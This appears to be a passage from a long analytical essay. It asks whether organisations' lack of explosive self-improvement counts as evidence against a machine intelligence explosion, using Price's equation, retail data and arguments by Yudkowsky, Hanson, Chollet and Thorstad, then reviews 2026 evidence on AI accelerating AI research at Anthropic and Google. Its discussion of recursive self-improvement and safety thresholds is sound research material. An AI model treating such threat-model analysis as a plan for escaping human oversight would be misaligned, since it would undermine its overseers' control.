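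A firm could try to keep its advances secret. Tyler, in a talk on companies as self-improving systems, picked out Google, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates and the National Security Agency as organisations that might grow explosively, because each had a large body of software that it kept to itself. He acknowledged that they could earn more by sharing some of it. He also pointed to public-key cryptography, which the security services discovered first and kept secret. But that lead lasted only a few years. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had the main ideas by 1973, and American academics published their own versions in 1976 and 1977.

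### Better shops replace worse ones

A population of organisations can also improve without any member learning anything, if the better ones grow and the worse ones close. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, found that this accounted for virtually all the growth in American retailers' labour productivity in the 1990s, as productive new stores displaced stores that were much less productive.

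These are stores, however, not companies. An earlier version of the study, *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, notes that much of the movement of business between stores took place inside the same firm. Smith, Blackwood and colleagues (2024), in *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade*, give three decades of figures that can be used to separate movement within firms from movement between them.

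| Share of retail productivity growth | 1987–1997 | 1997–2007 | 2007–2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New firms opening and old firms closing down | 34% | 16% | 29% |
| Existing firms opening and closing stores | 46% | 42% | 28% |
| Stores that stayed open | 20% | 42% | 43% |
| Total growth per year | 1.8% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Selection between companies, shown only in the first row, never explains much more than a third of the growth. The second row is mostly chains opening new stores. A chain that does this raises its own average productivity, so part of what looks like selection is closer to an existing organisation improving itself. In the third row, the stores that national chains kept open became 26% more productive between 1997 and 2007.

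The method also overstates the contribution of new stores. It compares each one with the average store of ten years earlier, so a new store that is only average for its time gets credit for a decade of general progress. Even so, the contribution of new firms was slightly negative in the last decade.

Selection between companies did remove weak ones. Single-store businesses that closed had been 29 to 36% less productive than those that survived. But selection can only move business towards the best existing shops, and someone still has to invent better ones.

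### Do companies evolve?

In biology, selection produces new designs because small accidental improvements accumulate over many generations. If companies evolved this way, they could keep improving as a population even if nobody understood how. Yudkowsky argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that companies don't evolve this way, at least not enough to matter.

He started from an equation that George Price published in 1970. In its simplest form, the average of some characteristic changes from one generation to the next by the covariance between that characteristic and relative fitness, which is the number of offspring an individual leaves compared with the average. The full equation, which *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) applies to simulated organisms, adds a term for changes between parent and offspring:

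w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the characteristic, w is the number of offspring, and a bar means an average over the population. Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. The first term on the right measures selection and the second measures transmission.

In a hypothetical group of six firms, two have a productivity of 80, two have 100 and two have 120. The weakest pair leaves one daughter firm between them, the middle pair two and the strongest pair three. The average number of daughters per firm is 1, and the covariance between productivity and number of daughters is 6.7. If the daughters copy their parents exactly, average productivity rises from 100 to 106.7. If a daughter inherits only half of its parent's difference from the average, because the rest depended on people who stayed with the parent, the daughters have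 productivities of 90, 100 and 110. The second term is −3.3, and the average rises to only 103.3.

Poor copying does far more damage over many generations, because it also erodes the gains that earlier generations passed on. In the next table, selection adds 6.7 in every generation, and each daughter inherits a fixed share of the difference in productivity between its parent and an ordinary new firm, which has a productivity of 100.

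| Share inherited | After 1 generation | After 4 | After 10 | In the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 106.7 | 126.7 | 166.7 | no limit |
| 90% | 106.0 | 120.6 | 139.1 | 160 |
| 50% | 103.3 | 106.3 | 106.7 | 106.7 |

If each generation of organisations inherits half of the previous generation's advantage, selection produces nearly all the improvement it ever will within four generations. After that, each generation loses about as much in copying as it gains from selection.

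Yudkowsky thought companies copied themselves badly, since much of a company's character comes from its key officers, and a chief executive can't be copied. DNA, by contrast, copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters. He also estimated that companies have had at most ten generations. A gene that gives a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population. If a generation of companies lasted 20 years, 768 generations would take more than 15,000 years.

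He also compared the information that bankruptcy supplies with the information needed to specify a company's features. If half of all companies fail in each generation, bankruptcy supplies one bit per generation. Ten bits are enough to pick the best of about a thousand designs, but a complex feature may take hundreds of bits to specify. People must therefore have designed such features. Bankruptcy only filters the results, much as we see more long-lived stars because the short-lived ones have burned out, even though new stars don't copy the survivors.

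This is a strong argument against expecting companies to evolve complex new designs by accident, but a much weaker one against the population view, because the essay accepts that people keep designing improvements. A reader of the essay added that a single round of selection can have dramatic results without creating anything complex. Retail chains spread in roughly this way.

### Franchises

Some businesses do copy themselves well. Participants in the reading group raised franchises as a counterexample to Yudkowsky. The owner of a new restaurant franchise gets the chain's menu, equipment and manual, and the new branch closely resembles every other. One participant replied that this works only for simple businesses whose customers value predictability. Another listed accounting firms, exam-preparation schools and offshore drilling, and pointed out that a company also copies itself whenever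 it opens an office or factory.

According to Price's equation, selection requires differences between firms as well as accurate copying, and a franchise tries to eliminate those differences. If every branch's productivity is between 99 and 101, even very strong selection can hardly move the average. Yudkowsky made the same point about self-copying machines. He approved of a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the machines' instructions, which would leave almost no heritable differences for selection to act on.

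Chains improve when someone deliberately departs from the standard. Jim Delligatti, who ran several McDonald's restaurants near Pittsburgh, began selling the Big Mac in 1967. Headquarters noticed that it sold well and put it on the national menu the following year. The idea spread through the whole chain without any restaurants having to close or new ones having to open.

Self-improvement may not require copying. One member of the reading group took Yudkowsky's argument to rule out any self-improvement loop for corporations. Another answered that Good's argument requires only that an organisation can create something more effective than itself, even if the two don't resemble each other. This seems right. Toyota's workers improved its factories for decades by repeatedly changing their own procedures, which they could do without better daughter companies replacing worse ones.

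### Routines as genes

The Big Mac example suggests that Yudkowsky counted the wrong generations. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines, its repeated patterns of work, to genes. A routine persists while the firm keeps using it, and becomes more common when the firm grows or another firm copies the routine. Unlike mutations, new routines don't appear purely at random, because firms that are doing badly search for better ones. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) uses the same analogy and adds that the knowledge in routines passes between organisations as well as from one generation to the next.

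On this account, a generation is the time it takes to copy a routine. That may be a few months, so a company could go through hundreds of generations in its lifetime. Price's equation still applies, but z now describes routines, and the second term can be large and positive because people improve what they copy. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022) applies the equation in this way to the rules of online communities, separating changes associated with a rule's success from other changes.

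The spread of routines between organisations is a better reply to the objection about too few generations than to the one about poor copying. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that other corporations were likely to copy a successful idea. Another replied that W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted statistical quality control to American manufacturers since the 1930s, and that few had adopted it even by the late 1980s. The first commenter then weakened "is likely to be" to "conceivably could be". The Indian textile trial gives firmer evidence that management practices spread slowly between firms and fade within them. If plants kept dropping half of their practices every nine years, less than a thousandth would survive for a century. Written designs and software last much better, so organisations as a group probably accumulate improvements in their products and machines more reliably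 than in how they manage people.

### Whose improvement is it?

Suppose every new firm opens with productivity 2% higher than that of firms that opened a year earlier, and no firm changes afterwards. If firms keep opening and closing at a steady rate, average productivity will grow by 2% a year indefinitely, though no organisation ever improves. Real firms do improve, but the example shows that we can't infer from an economy's growth how far any existing organisation can improve.

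The world economy bears directly on the question only if it is itself an organisation. It might count as one under Benthall's definition, a bunch of people "coordinated somehow", because prices coordinate people. But the world economy has no purpose of its own, and nobody can decide to put its gains into improving it further. Calling it a corporate singularity therefore changes the question, which was about an organisation that sets out to improve itself and ends up far beyond its starting capacity.

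The growth of organisations as a group is evidence against a low limit on what organisations can become. The best companies today can do things that no company of 1820 could have done at any price, and an old company can reach the same level by adopting what others have invented. Most of its gain would then come from those others, just as the reactor's steady output depended on neutrons from outside.

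If progress takes thousands of small insights from many places, as Hanson argued, a firm would find it hard to run away alone, because it would have to replace everything it now learns from others. In the example of the 21 firms, a firm that kept its own improvements secret and ignored everyone else's would have a k of 0.3, and it would level off while the other 20 kept improving.

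## Does the absence of a corporate explosion count against a machine one?

If a company that works alone levels off, perhaps a machine that tries to improve itself will level off too. The argument from companies to machines has four steps:

1. Organisations are more capable than individual people.
2. Organisations try to improve themselves.
3. No organisation has improved itself explosively.
4. So being more capable than a person, and trying to improve, isn't enough to set off an explosion.

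The fourth statement follows from the other three. It contradicts the simplest version of Good's argument, in which a machine only has to become better at design than the people who built it. To rule out a machine explosion, though, the argument needs a fifth claim, that machines would have no important advantage over organisations in improving themselves.

### The case at its strongest

Benthall gives examples of firms that buy computers and pay for AI research, so one can't reply that organisations don't want to become more intelligent or that they lack the means.

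In a podcast, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), Hanson also argued that we should start by giving a sudden superintelligence a very low probability, partly because firms are already superintelligences of a kind and improve only slowly. There have also been many firms. If the world had 10,000 large companies at any time in the past fifty years, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploding in any decade, we would expect about fifty to have exploded by now.

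Hanson mainly disputes the idea that one project could outpace everyone else. His book *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, describes the scenario he doubts. In it, a single AI system and a small team, with tiny resources by world standards, find a big innovation in AI software design and use it to improve very quickly. Large companies have far more money and staff than this team, and none has done anything similar.

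Hanson does expect fast growth, however. Yudkowsky cites a 1998 paper in which Hanson predicted that machine intelligence would make the world economy double in a month to a year. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. So one can accept Hanson's argument from firms and still expect machines to transform the economy very fast, as long as many of them do it together.

### Wal-Mart and South Korea

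In 2014 two members of the reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discussed whether the argument for an explosion should cover organisations. One wrote that Wal-Mart and South Korea had broader abilities than any living person but were unlikely to improve themselves explosively. The other asked why organisations should be an exception if anything else that became more intelligent than a human would probably explode, and whether the only reason was that they had been superintelligent for a while and hadn't exploded yet.

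The first participant suggested that an organisation might improve itself far beyond its starting capacity through a breakthrough, such as a drug that made its staff more intelligent. To dominate its rivals, it would also need a large head start or a method that they couldn't or wouldn't copy. The second participant replied that this confused whether an organisation could rapidly become much more intelligent with whether it could do so before others caught up. This participant added that the usual arguments for an AI explosion didn't seem to depend on the AI being software, so anyone who expected an explosion from AI but not from organisations needed to explain why. The second participant didn't expect an explosion in organisations soon, and thought such explanations were fairly easy to find.

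The point about software holds for Good's argument, which would apply equally to an organisation that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. No real company does. Arbital argues that corporate strategy is more like playing Go than designing an aircraft, and that companies are usually worse at it than their cleverest employee. Redesigning a company is mostly strategy, so a firm could be far better than any engineer at designing aircraft but no better than its best manager at designing firms. The first premise is therefore weakest for the skill that matters most here, although a firm can also improve itself by writing better software, and that work can be divided among many people.

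The second premise is also doubtful, because a company may spend heavily on its products while showing little interest in making better decisions. Arbital gives the example of internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. Very few companies have tried them, perhaps because the results tend to embarrass overconfident managers.

Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", the key assumption behind an explosion. It holds that an increase in a system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, which means a multiplication factor k of at least 1. An explanation of why machines might undergo an explosion when firms haven't must therefore give a reason to expect a higher k for machines.

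### What a machine could do that a firm can't

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon offered several such reasons in their 2012 survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. A digital mind could use more computing power, communicate faster, and work through longer chains of steps in the same time. Its owners, or the mind itself, could copy and edit it. Its copies could share the same goals, and it might reason with fewer biases than people do.

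A commenter on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* referred Benthall to this list. Benthall replied that an organisation's abilities include those of its computers, so most of the advantages "apply just as well to organizations", and he asked for one that doesn't. The commenter didn't name one, but Arbital's list of differences suggests four candidates.

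The first is that a machine could rewrite its own basic algorithms, whereas a corporation does most of its thinking in human brains, which it can't redesign. This is a difference of kind for the human part of an organisation but only of degree for the organisation as a whole, because a company can rewrite its programs, as Benthall pointed out, and those programs do a growing share of its work. A company may also have access to every line of its software and still not know how to improve it, and a machine could have the same problem with its own algorithms.

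Yudkowsky argues that farming, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, but nobody could use the gains to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. On this view, no human organisation has ever tested what happens when the thinker itself improves. This seems slightly too strong, since writing and schooling changed how people think, though neither came close to redesigning a brain.

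The second difference, speed, is one of degree, but it is very large. Hiring more people doesn't make any of them think faster. According to *Superintelligence 5*, digital components could run about ten million times as fast as neurons. That figure overstates how much faster a machine would think. If a program needed 10,000 steps in a row to do what a brain does in one, it would think only a thousand times as fast as the brain.

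Thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't make research a thousand times faster, because researchers also have to wait for experiments. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought that much faster might make progress only fifty times faster. That figure implies that thinking takes up about 98% of the time, which is hard to believe of a field that spends so much time running large experiments. But he assumed that the researchers would choose smaller experiments to avoid waiting. If they couldn't, the experiments would hold them back, as process development did at Intel.

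The third difference is the size of a single mind. A company that needs more brainpower has to hire more people, who then have to communicate with one another. A machine could run one larger mind, with much faster connections between its parts. This is a difference in kind, because people can't merge their brains, and a company can't remove it by buying ordinary computers. How much it matters depends on how much better a larger mind would be at the work. Yudkowsky argues from the growth of our ancestors' brains that the returns to brain size were increasing, but this is indirect evidence about machines.

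Finally, a machine could make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. A firm can copy its programs at almost no cost, but it cannot copy its best engineer. Its employees do cooperate, but less completely than the copies would, because they have private interests that the copies would not. An executive, for example, may reject a profitable plan for fear of personal legal trouble. Benthall replied that firms encourage loyalty with bonuses and share options, and nations encourage it with a shared identity. His opponent answered that so many methods exist because loyalty is very valuable and none of them works well.

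The copies might not cooperate perfectly either. Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter argued that copies of a person would soon have different experiences and become more like identical twins, and that coordinating thousands of them would be only slightly easier than coordinating thousands of strangers. That is probably too pessimistic for software that its makers can reset. Identical copies would also tend to share blind spots, so a thousand of them would produce less variety than a thousand different people.

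Benthall was therefore right about speed and editing wherever computers do the work, but in 2012 nobody could buy large minds or copies of skilled researchers. His reply also weakens the case for using companies as evidence about machines. If organisations can acquire a machine's advantages by buying machines, we can learn little about firms whose researchers are mostly programs from the record of firms that had only human researchers.

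### Science as the comparison

Other human institutions besides firms have tried to improve their own methods. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, the creator of a widely used machine-learning library, compared AI with military empires, robot-building factories and, above all, science, which he thought was perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Better instruments and theories help scientists make further discoveries, yet he judged that physics had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. He explained this by bottlenecks, the growing difficulty of communication, and the longer training that each new generation needs. He concluded that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially in practice.

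Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world economic output refutes the claim that growth isn't exponential. It does, but steady exponential growth isn't an explosion, so the graph gives little support to the case for one. Whether progress in physics looks linear also depends on how it is measured, as with chess ratings.

His better reply was to ask why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't also rule out human beings. A chimpanzee's intelligence depends on its body and surroundings too, and even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket. Someone who watched a thousand troops of chimpanzees for a million years and saw none of them develop technology would have excellent evidence about chimpanzees, but would be wrong to conclude that no slightly different ape could develop it.

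Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself. It surpassed all human players in three days, although people had studied the game for thousands of years, so the limits of a human institution didn't limit the machine. But Go has exact rules, and a program can play millions of games quickly and find out at once who won. A company that wants to test a new drug or management structure has to wait months or years. Software that can be tested automatically is much more like Go.

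Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but blamed human bureaucracy, which he didn't expect to hold back a single unified machine. Phil Goetz had made a similar argument in the reading group. Using four lists of important advances, he found that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so total output stayed about the same. Goetz thought that scientists couldn't keep up with each other's work, and that fixing this would have effects like those of a fast singularity.

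Others in the group thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were simple and won a Nobel Prize. Within a few years, a publishable experiment could require stacking graphene and another material in perfectly clean layers, attaching wires at exact points, and then destroying the surface underneath. Goetz's figures seem to imply that science would progress as fast today if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, and the same person asked whether it really would.

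This disagreement matters for machines because a machine could avoid a slowdown in science caused by poor communication between people, but not one caused by the remaining discoveries being harder.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) takes the second view. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so growth per dollar roughly halved. He adds that even if machines had many mental advantages, each new improvement could still be harder to make than the last.

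He also argues that the claim of an explosion needs unusually strong evidence because the growth has to continue for so long. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of world population, made when the population had been growing faster and faster. The model predicted an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed, and the population that year was just over eight billion.

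The population example shows that accelerating growth can stop, but gives little indication of when machine improvement would stop. The argument that ideas get harder to find is stronger, though it doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. A commenter under Benthall's post noted that returns to research were diminishing during the centuries in which humanity achieved the most. In the growth model Ord describes, research can still accelerate if the research workforce grows along with capacity. One of Thorstad's own examples, the computer chip, counts against him, because chip research would have accelerated if companies could have hired enough people.

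AI developers may not need to hire more researchers, because better AI software lets them run more or better automated researchers on the same computers. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. In models of this kind, progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for experiments to find out. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that an explosion would happen, but the record of human research doesn't rule one out.

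### How much should the record count?

The answer depends on why someone expected a machine explosion. Suppose a person gives some probability to each of three views. They think that if the first view is true, there was only a 10% chance of seeing no corporate explosion by now. If either of the other two is true, its absence is no surprise.

| View | Before considering organisations | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
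| Anything more capable than a person that tries to improve itself will explode | 20% | 2% |
| Only something with a machine's special advantages will explode | 30% | 37% |
| Nothing will explode | 50% | 61% |

The first two views imply a machine explosion. The record nearly eliminates the first but makes the second more likely, so the probability of a machine explosion falls only from 50% to 39%. If the person had started with 45% on the first view and 5% on the second, it would have fallen from 50% to 16%. These figures are invented, but they show that how much the record should change someone's mind depends on how they first divided their probability between the two views.

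The absence of an explosion in ten thousand companies is weaker evidence against a machine explosion than ten thousand independent tests would be. The companies all relied on human brains, so whatever stopped one may have stopped the rest.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth claim, that machines have no important advantage over organisations. This looks false for copying skilled researchers and for building larger minds. Whether it is true for speed depends on how much research has to wait for experiments. Someone who expects a machine explosion because of these advantages should lower their estimate only a little because no firm has exploded. Thorstad's evidence should probably count for more, because it concerns the difficulty of the problems as well as the limits of the people working on them.

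## Are AI developers now an exception?

Until recently, every organisation relied on people to do its research. AI developers now use the models they sell to do part of theirs. When a model gets better at programming, it can help to build its successor, and the developer can run as many copies as its chips allow. At Intel, faster computers couldn't speed up the physical experiments, so one step in the loop stayed slow. Many of an AI developer's slow steps are tasks that people still do better than models, and the next model may take over some of them.

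Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its figures range from a doubling to a 45-fold increase, mostly because they measure different things.

### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. Before Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

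The figures kept rising. Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, 2026).

Anthropic warned in June that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. The later figure supports this warning, because engineers probably didn't become more than five times as productive from one quarter to the next. However, the two figures may not count exactly the same code.

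The company also surveyed people from its research teams in March 2026. The median estimate among the 130 respondents was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have with no AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains what this would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would do just as well without AI if its technical employees could work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The essay describes this equivalence as very unlikely.

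Anthropic itself expects the true figure was somewhat lower. People are bad at judging their own speed. In an early 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also criticised the small sample and wording of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a February risk report.

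Tests with a fixed goal don't depend on anyone's impressions. With each new model, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original program was, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast, but the difference between the two models is still striking.

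Claude is weaker at deciding what to do. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, acted as judge and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers took a wrong turn at one decision in ten, always following Claude would give them a better next step only about a quarter of the time.

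When people choose the problem, though, Claude can do a lot of the remaining work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

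Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that AI developers regularly publish how much of their research AI performs. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Even if these figures are right, they don't directly measure how much faster the work goes. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 35% faster.

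### From code to research

The same arithmetic, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, applies whenever AI speeds up only part of the work. If half the work can't be sped up, the whole can at most double in speed, however fast the other half becomes.

| Share of the work that stays at its old speed | Overall speed if the rest is 8 times as fast | If the rest takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- |
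| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.3 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 5.9 times | 20 times |

Anthropic has already met this limit. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck, and employees came up with far more ideas than the company could pursue. But Anthropic also uses Claude to review code, and a retrospective check found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If models take over enough of the remaining work to move the company from the first row of the table to the second, the limit rises from two to five.

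Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried in July to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff were doing from the eightfold increase in code. The simplest version of the calculation is

research output = √(code × other work)

This assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that AI hasn't helped with anything else, that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that people divide their time sensibly. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

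That is more than the table's limit of two because, in the formula, extra code can replace other work. For example, a researcher who can't tell which of ten designs is best might once have spent a week thinking about it, but can now have Claude program and test all ten.

Kwa has a good reason to allow for the possibility that code can partly replace other work. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, researchers would have needed at most twice as much code, because they could only double their other work even if coding took no time. They actually produced eight times as much, so either code can partly replace other work, or they were writing a great deal of code that their research didn't need.

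If code can replace other work, how easily it does so hardly matters. An eightfold increase can come from extremely fast coding that takes up little of the day, or from moderately faster coding that takes up most of it. The following figures come from Kwa's more general model, in which "elasticity" measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. An elasticity of 1 gives the square-root formula.

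| Elasticity | Code written per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Research output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The calculation is much more sensitive to the value of the code. In METR's 2025 trial, ten programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If the same were true at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be 4.4-fold, and research output would have risen 2.1 times. Nate Rush suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of what remained after correcting for this might be nearly worthless. Those assumptions would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and 1.6 times as much research.

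Kwa settled on about 2.5. This isn't implausible, because it requires only machines that type code for people, not the better-than-human designers that I. J. Good's argument needs. But the later 45-fold figure would give 6.7, which would mean that Anthropic's researchers had become more than twice as productive in three months. It seems more likely that the extra code was worth less.

Faster researchers also don't make the whole company's research go equally fast, because they need computing power for their experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has proposed the rule

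pace of progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With the same computing power, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up progress by a factor of about 1.8. To double the pace, they would need to be 3.5 times as productive. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. The staff's own estimate that they are four times as productive fits less well, since it would imply a factor of 2.1. *My picture of the present in AI* assumes that productivity gains have a smaller effect on progress, and guesses that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

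### How fast the models are improving

The pace can also be measured from the models themselves. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, staffing and computing power. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

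Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the calculation. Anthropic keeps an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the figure drops to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

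The evidence for a higher rate of AI progress comes largely from models the public hasn't seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. A single jump would be a one-time gain, while a higher rate would add more every year. The recent internal models fit a higher rate better.

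The result also depends on the index, since a point at the top of a scale may be easier or harder to gain than one lower down, as with chess ratings. But a different scale gives a similar answer. According to Anthropic's June essay, the length of the tasks that AI models can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles every four, which is 1.75 times as fast.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this highly uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster. But METR also thought that other factors had played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

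Progress has accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Around then, developers were learning to train models that reason through a problem before they answer. METR's comparison period begins just before this, so METR isn't counting the same acceleration twice. But the earlier acceleration shows that a new technique can nearly double the pace by itself.

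Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed this evidence because the evidence could help other AI developers. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's conclusion deserves some weight, since METR took no payment from Anthropic and criticised the company openly, but it is closer to an informed opinion than to a published measurement.

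A smaller study avoids many of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from the end of November, participants had eight hours of their own time to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly gave each of them either an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

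This is almost the experiment that the surveying firm would have to run on its mapping software, because it measures how much one improvement in the tool helps with the next piece of work. But it tested a single task with a clear goal, which is where Claude does best, and didn't include choosing what to work on. Results on broader work are less impressive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen sums up the early evidence from a test called InnovationEval as "No". METR likewise found that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic saw signs that it might soon be able to.

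### The August risk report

Anthropic published its own estimate in August 2026, three months before METR's. It said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not quite doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up factor of just under two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

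The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, and said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

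The company has reason to overstate its pace, because a fast pace appeals to people who might buy its shares. It also has reason to understate it, because a pace just under the threshold spares it some obligations. The outside estimate is therefore more valuable, even though most of its evidence is missing.

### Google's different answer

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on one of the company's models, reports that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also reports that AI is automating some components of the research while people remain involved.

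*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company's index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

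One developer reports a doubling and the other reports no gain, though AI writes most of the code at both. The simplest explanation is that Claude is better at research than Google's models were. *My picture of the present in AI* says DeepMind's models are substantially worse at programming and working independently, and guesses that the company therefore gets a smaller speed-up. The two companies may also have measured differently, and METR's figure for all developers together was only 1.4.

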